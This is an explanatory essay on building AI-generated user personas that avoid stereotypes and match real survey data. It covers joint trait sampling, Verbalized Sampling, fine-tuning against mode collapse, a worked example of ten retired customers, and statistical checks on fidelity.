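Park and colleagues paid each participant $60, about $63,000 in total. A cheaper method is to take traits from an existing census or survey and let the model write only the prose. *Personagram* (2026) notes that language models can now produce detailed personas grounded in census records or opinion polls.

The builder has to draw the traits together. In the invented figures for retired secretaries, 35% have no smartphone, 50% garden, and 20% fit both descriptions. A program that draws the two traits separately will give both to 0.35 × 0.50 = 17.5% of the profiles. To get the right figure, it can draw gardening first and then use the share of gardeners who have no smartphone, which is 20/50, or 40%:

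P(garden and no smartphone) = 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20

If a profile has ten traits drawn one at a time, the last draw depends on the other nine traits, and few surveys are large enough to estimate that relationship. A simpler solution is to pick a survey respondent at random and copy all of that person's relevant answers into one profile. This preserves every combination of answers in the survey, although a small survey may miss rare combinations.

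The benefit depends on which traits the builder draws from data. The simulations given only correct demographic facts about each participant still produced answers that varied too little and followed political ideology too closely. Participants' answers to related survey questions, by contrast, were as useful as a two-hour interview. A bank designing an app should therefore draw people's experience with phones and online payments from data, not just their age and former occupation.

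Park and colleagues did not ask readers whether the simulated people were believable. A profile copied from a respondent combines traits that one real person reported, but a reader who does not know this may still find the combination odd.

### Grouping the data before the model writes

Many companies have survey answers from their own users. Shin, Hedderich and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Human–AI Workflows for Generating Personas*, compared three ways of turning such answers into personas with GPT-4:

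- The model does everything.
- A researcher chooses the characteristic that separates the groups, such as people's reasons for wanting children, and the model sorts and describes the users.
- Researchers also sort the users, with help from software that finds similar texts, and the model only summarises each group.

The team ran each procedure 100 times on 20 survey responses that GPT-3.5 had written. The personas were closest in meaning to the responses when people did the sorting. All three procedures approximately reproduced the median age, but not the spread of ages. When the model did everything, the shares for gender, marital status and plans for children did not differ significantly from the data, which was not true of the other two procedures.

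In a second study, 20 designers wrote personas from real people's responses about courses on AI. They then rated one another's personas and generated ones without knowing who had written them. The generated personas were closer in meaning to the responses than the designers' were. Generated personas made from data that people had sorted did not differ significantly from the designers' in ratings for credibility and five other qualities.

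The better match to the data thus did not detectably reduce believability, although 20 raters could easily miss a small reduction. Shin and colleagues did not measure stereotyping. Their method should reduce it when the data contradict the stereotype, because the model has real answers to summarise. But a summary leaves out people who differ from the rest of their group, so it can replace a stereotype with an average and still make the group look too uniform.

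### Names and interviews in place of labels

In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested whether wording alone can reduce stereotypes. Their prompts conveyed race and gender with a label ("a Hispanic woman"), a form-like phrase ("a person of gender 'female'") or a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"). The prompts also varied in format. Some told the model it was the person, some asked it to think of such a person, and some began an interview in which the person had already given these details. Five openly available models then wrote self-descriptions and social media profiles for 15 groups, and answered survey questions for eight of those groups.

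Surnames and the interview format reduced the number of marked words in every model. Models mentioned resilience less often when describing Black people, and heritage less often when describing anyone who was not White. In most models, the texts about each group also became more varied. With labels, models sometimes responded in Spanish to English prompts about Hispanic people. Surnames and interviews nearly eliminated this.

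The survey answers improved less. Lutz and colleagues measured how far the models' answers would have to shift to match those of real Americans from the same group. The best model, OLMo 2 7B, had an average distance of 0.14 when the prompt directly assigned it a labelled identity and 0.12 when the same label was given in an interview format. Random answers had a distance of 0.25. With surnames, the distance stayed at 0.14 in all three formats, so in this model surnames removed stereotyped words without making the opinions more accurate.

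One possible reason is that a surname gives a model less information about the group. A surname can also mislead the model, as when Jeanbaptiste, which Lutz and colleagues used for Black Americans, produced a history enthusiast from Paris. They tested only race and gender, so their results may not apply to Ingrid, whose stereotype comes mainly from her age and former job. They also did not ask readers whether the descriptions were believable.

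### Asking for several people at once

Zhang and colleagues attribute narrow output to raters' preference for familiar text, and they proposed Verbalized Sampling as a remedy. It involves prompting the model for several answers and a probability for each, instead of a single answer. A builder could ask for five profiles of retired secretaries, have a program pick one at random according to the stated probabilities, and repeat until there are enough profiles.

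The reasoning is that post-training pushes a model toward the most typical response to each kind of request. The most typical response to "describe a retired secretary" is one stereotyped woman, whereas a typical response to a request for several secretaries, each with a probability, is a varied list.

In creative writing, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as ordinary prompts did. People also rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

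| Task | One answer per request | Several answers | Several answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Most of the gain for jokes came from asking for several answers at once, while almost all of the gain for stories came from also asking for their probabilities. When Zhang and colleagues asked for stories beginning "Without a goodbye", the three written with ordinary prompting were all about a woman called Elara vanishing. With Verbalized Sampling, the stories were about an email from a friend, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing at a club.

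In the test closest to a user profile, one model simulated people while another tried to persuade them to give money to charity. Verbalized Sampling brought the distribution of donations closer to that of real people in the same situation. GPT-4.1 with Verbalized Sampling matched a smaller model trained on real conversations. The simulated people still used more complex language than the real ones.

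Zhang and colleagues did not test stereotypes in personas or ask whether readers believed in the people described. Treating the stated probabilities as facts about a population is also risky. When asked for American states, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of training text. Its probabilities for retired secretaries would likewise reflect how people write about them. Zhang and colleagues also offer a version of the prompt that allows only answers with a probability below 0.10. This increases variety, but even if half of all retired secretaries garden, it could exclude those who do.

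The method may not recover all the lost variety. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, asked models for several different stories at once, without asking for their probabilities. The stories became more varied, but were still less varied than those of the base models. Their own remedy labels the training texts with topics and other features, and prevents post-training from changing how the model chooses these labels. In a small model, it closed about 85% of the gap for stories. Only developers can use it, because it changes the original training.

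### Fine-tuning on real answers

Builders who have enough data can fine-tune a finished model. In September 2026, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reported an experiment that trained four small models on real answers to three large surveys. Each prompt gave a question and a demographic group. The researchers then compared how often two answers to the same question agree:

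collision ratio = chance that two model answers match / chance that two people's answers match

A ratio of 1 means the right amount of variety, and a higher ratio means too little. Before training, three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After training on about 3,000 examples, all four models were within 10% of 1 on all three surveys.

In a separate experiment on computer programs, two models wrote programs that varied more than human solutions did, and two wrote programs that varied less. Training on human solutions moved all four closer to the human level. This shows that fine-tuning can correct both too much and too little variety, but the evidence about simulated people covers only models with too little.

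Training on too few examples can make the problem worse. One model started with nearly the right variety on the American General Social Survey, but its ratio rose to 2.22 early in training before recovering.

The right amount of variety also does not guarantee the right answers. If 80% of a group support a proposal, two members will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A model that has only 20% of them support it gets the same figure. The researchers prove that the error in the collision probability can't exceed a limit:

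|C_model − C_people| ≤ √KL

Here *C* is the chance that two answers match, and KL measures how far the model's distribution is from the real one. A model that gets the distribution right must therefore get the variety right, but the reverse doesn't follow.

Park and colleagues' results show how much the training data matter. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model on other participants' answers to the survey questions it had to predict. The model matched 75.2% of answers when it was also given each person's interview and survey data, but only 62.2% when it was given demographic facts instead. In the economic games, the fine-tuned models gave nearly everyone the same answer. The method also requires real answers to the questions of interest, and a company that already has them may not need a simulation.

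### Ten retired people

Suppose a company needs ten profiles of retired people. In a survey (invented here), 30% of its retired customers enjoy technology, 40% use it when they have to, and 30% avoid it. Half of these customers are former office workers, of whom 20% avoid technology, and half did manual work, of whom 40% avoid it.

Ten independent draws would produce exactly three, four and three people only about 8% of the time:

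10! / (3! × 4! × 3!) × 0.3³ × 0.4⁴ × 0.3³ = 0.078

The company therefore fixes the numbers in advance. It makes ten cards with the right combinations of work and attitude, and gives the model one card at a time. It prompts the model to keep the facts on the card and, if the attitude is unusual for such a person, to briefly explain it with one cause from the person's life.

| Person | Former job | Attitude to technology | Cause |
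|---|---|---|---|
| Ingrid, 72 | Secretary | Enjoys it | Took over a rowing club's accounts when the treasurer fell ill |
| Tomas, 68 | Insurance clerk | Enjoys it | Learned video editing to restore his brother's home films |
| Ruth, 75 | Payroll officer | Uses it when necessary | |
| Karin, 70 | Receptionist | Uses it when necessary | |
| Daniel, 74 | Programmer | Avoids it | Lost savings in an online fraud |
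| Piotr, 69 | Bricklayer | Enjoys it | Started playing chess online while recovering from a fall |
| Aisha, 71 | Hospital cleaner | Uses it when necessary | |
| Frank, 77 | Bus driver | Uses it when necessary | |
| Elena, 73 | Seamstress | Avoids it | |
| George, 80 | Farm worker | Avoids it | |

The causes are meant to make unexpected people believable, but research supports this only indirectly. Busselle and Bilandzic's account of how readers follow stories predicts that an explanation can resolve a reader's doubt. In Shin and colleagues' interviews, 11 of the 20 designers wanted a persona's background to explain its behaviour.

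Shin and colleagues then changed their prompt so that the model linked each persona's motives to earlier details, used more emotional language and emphasised the most common characteristics. A new group of 31 user researchers rated these personas higher than the designers' own for consistency, empathy and willingness to use them, but not significantly higher for credibility. The new personas did not score significantly higher than those from the old prompt on any quality. Because the researchers made all three changes at once and did not single out unusual traits, the experiment cannot show whether briefly explaining the cause of an unusual trait restores believability.

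A cause also adds an invented fact. One person in this set has lost savings to fraud, which a reader could take to mean that 10% of customers have. If only the unusual people get causes, readers may conclude that a bricklayer needs an accident to become interested in computers. The company could avoid this by explaining some of the others too, for example by saying why George never bought a phone.

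### What the corrections cost

Traits drawn separately can contradict each other. Ten traits form 45 pairs, and if each pair has a 1% chance of being impossible, the share of profiles with at least one contradiction is

1 − 0.99⁴⁵ = 0.36

A filter can remove these profiles, but it may also remove profiles that describe unusual people who exist. Contradictions can also arise from real data. When Shin and colleagues' model summarised mixed groups, it sometimes produced a persona whose gender was "Male/Female" or whose marital status was "Single/Married".

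Overcorrection hides real differences between groups. When Doan and colleagues chose occupations independently of region to avoid too many Swiss watchmakers, they also removed any real regional differences in occupation. If the company's ten cards gave both groups of workers the same attitudes, nobody would see that former manual workers are twice as likely to avoid technology. Lutz and colleagues argue that the goal should depend on the task, so self-descriptions should not differ solely by race or gender, but survey answers should differ as much as real people's do. A design persona should follow the first rule for hobbies and turns of phrase, and the second for anything that affects how the person uses the product.

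Real interviews create a privacy problem. Chapman and colleagues' random descriptions with nine or more attributes matched nobody in their consumer surveys, so nine true facts about a real person may be enough to identify her, and a two-hour interview contains far more. Park and colleagues have not released their interviews or the simulations built from them, and the participants agreed only to academic use. This protects the participants but makes the results harder to check, a criticism made in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Independent checks would be useful because three members of Park's team later founded a company that develops such simulations.

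Builders may be able to keep less of each interview. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of every transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. When they replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, accuracy was 68.7%. A summary omits the person's own wording but can still contain identifying facts.

Reviewers from the group described can catch errors that outsiders miss, but they may disagree with one another. One retired secretary may find the first Ingrid insulting, while another recognises her sister. Both can be right, because one objects to how often such portraits appear and the other judges whether the woman could exist. It helps to ask separately whether the person could exist, how many of 100 group members are like her, and whether the portrayal is objectionable. Researchers can answer the second question with survey data, but a portrayal that most reviewers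 accept can still insult the others. A small panel may also miss the objection. If one group member in five would object, a panel of three has a 51% chance (0.8³) of including none of them.

### Checking a set of profiles

Anyone who uses generated profiles can test their fidelity by counting traits and comparing the counts with real data.

| Part of fidelity | What to calculate | Sign of a problem |
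|---|---|---|
| Averages | The share of profiles with each important trait | The share differs from the real one by more than chance would explain |
| Spread | The collision ratio for each question | Above 1, the profiles are too alike; below 1, they are too varied |
| Group differences | The gap between two groups, divided by the real gap | Above 1, the set exaggerates the difference; near 0, it hides it; below 0, it reverses it |
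| Combinations | The share of profiles with both of two traits | The share differs from the real one even though each trait is as common as it should be |

Ten profiles are too few for these checks. If the true share is 30%, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 10), or 14 percentage points, so a set with only one or two technology avoiders could easily occur by chance. With 200 profiles, the standard error is about 3 points. The company should generate a few hundred profiles with the same procedure, check those, and then select the ten it needs.

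The checks should also include traits that the builder did not draw from the data. The company's profiles will match the survey on attitudes to technology because the cards specify those attitudes. A better test is a survey question that the cards left out, such as whether the person pays bills online. The company can have the model answer it for every profile and compare the averages, spread, group differences and combinations with those in the real customers' answers.
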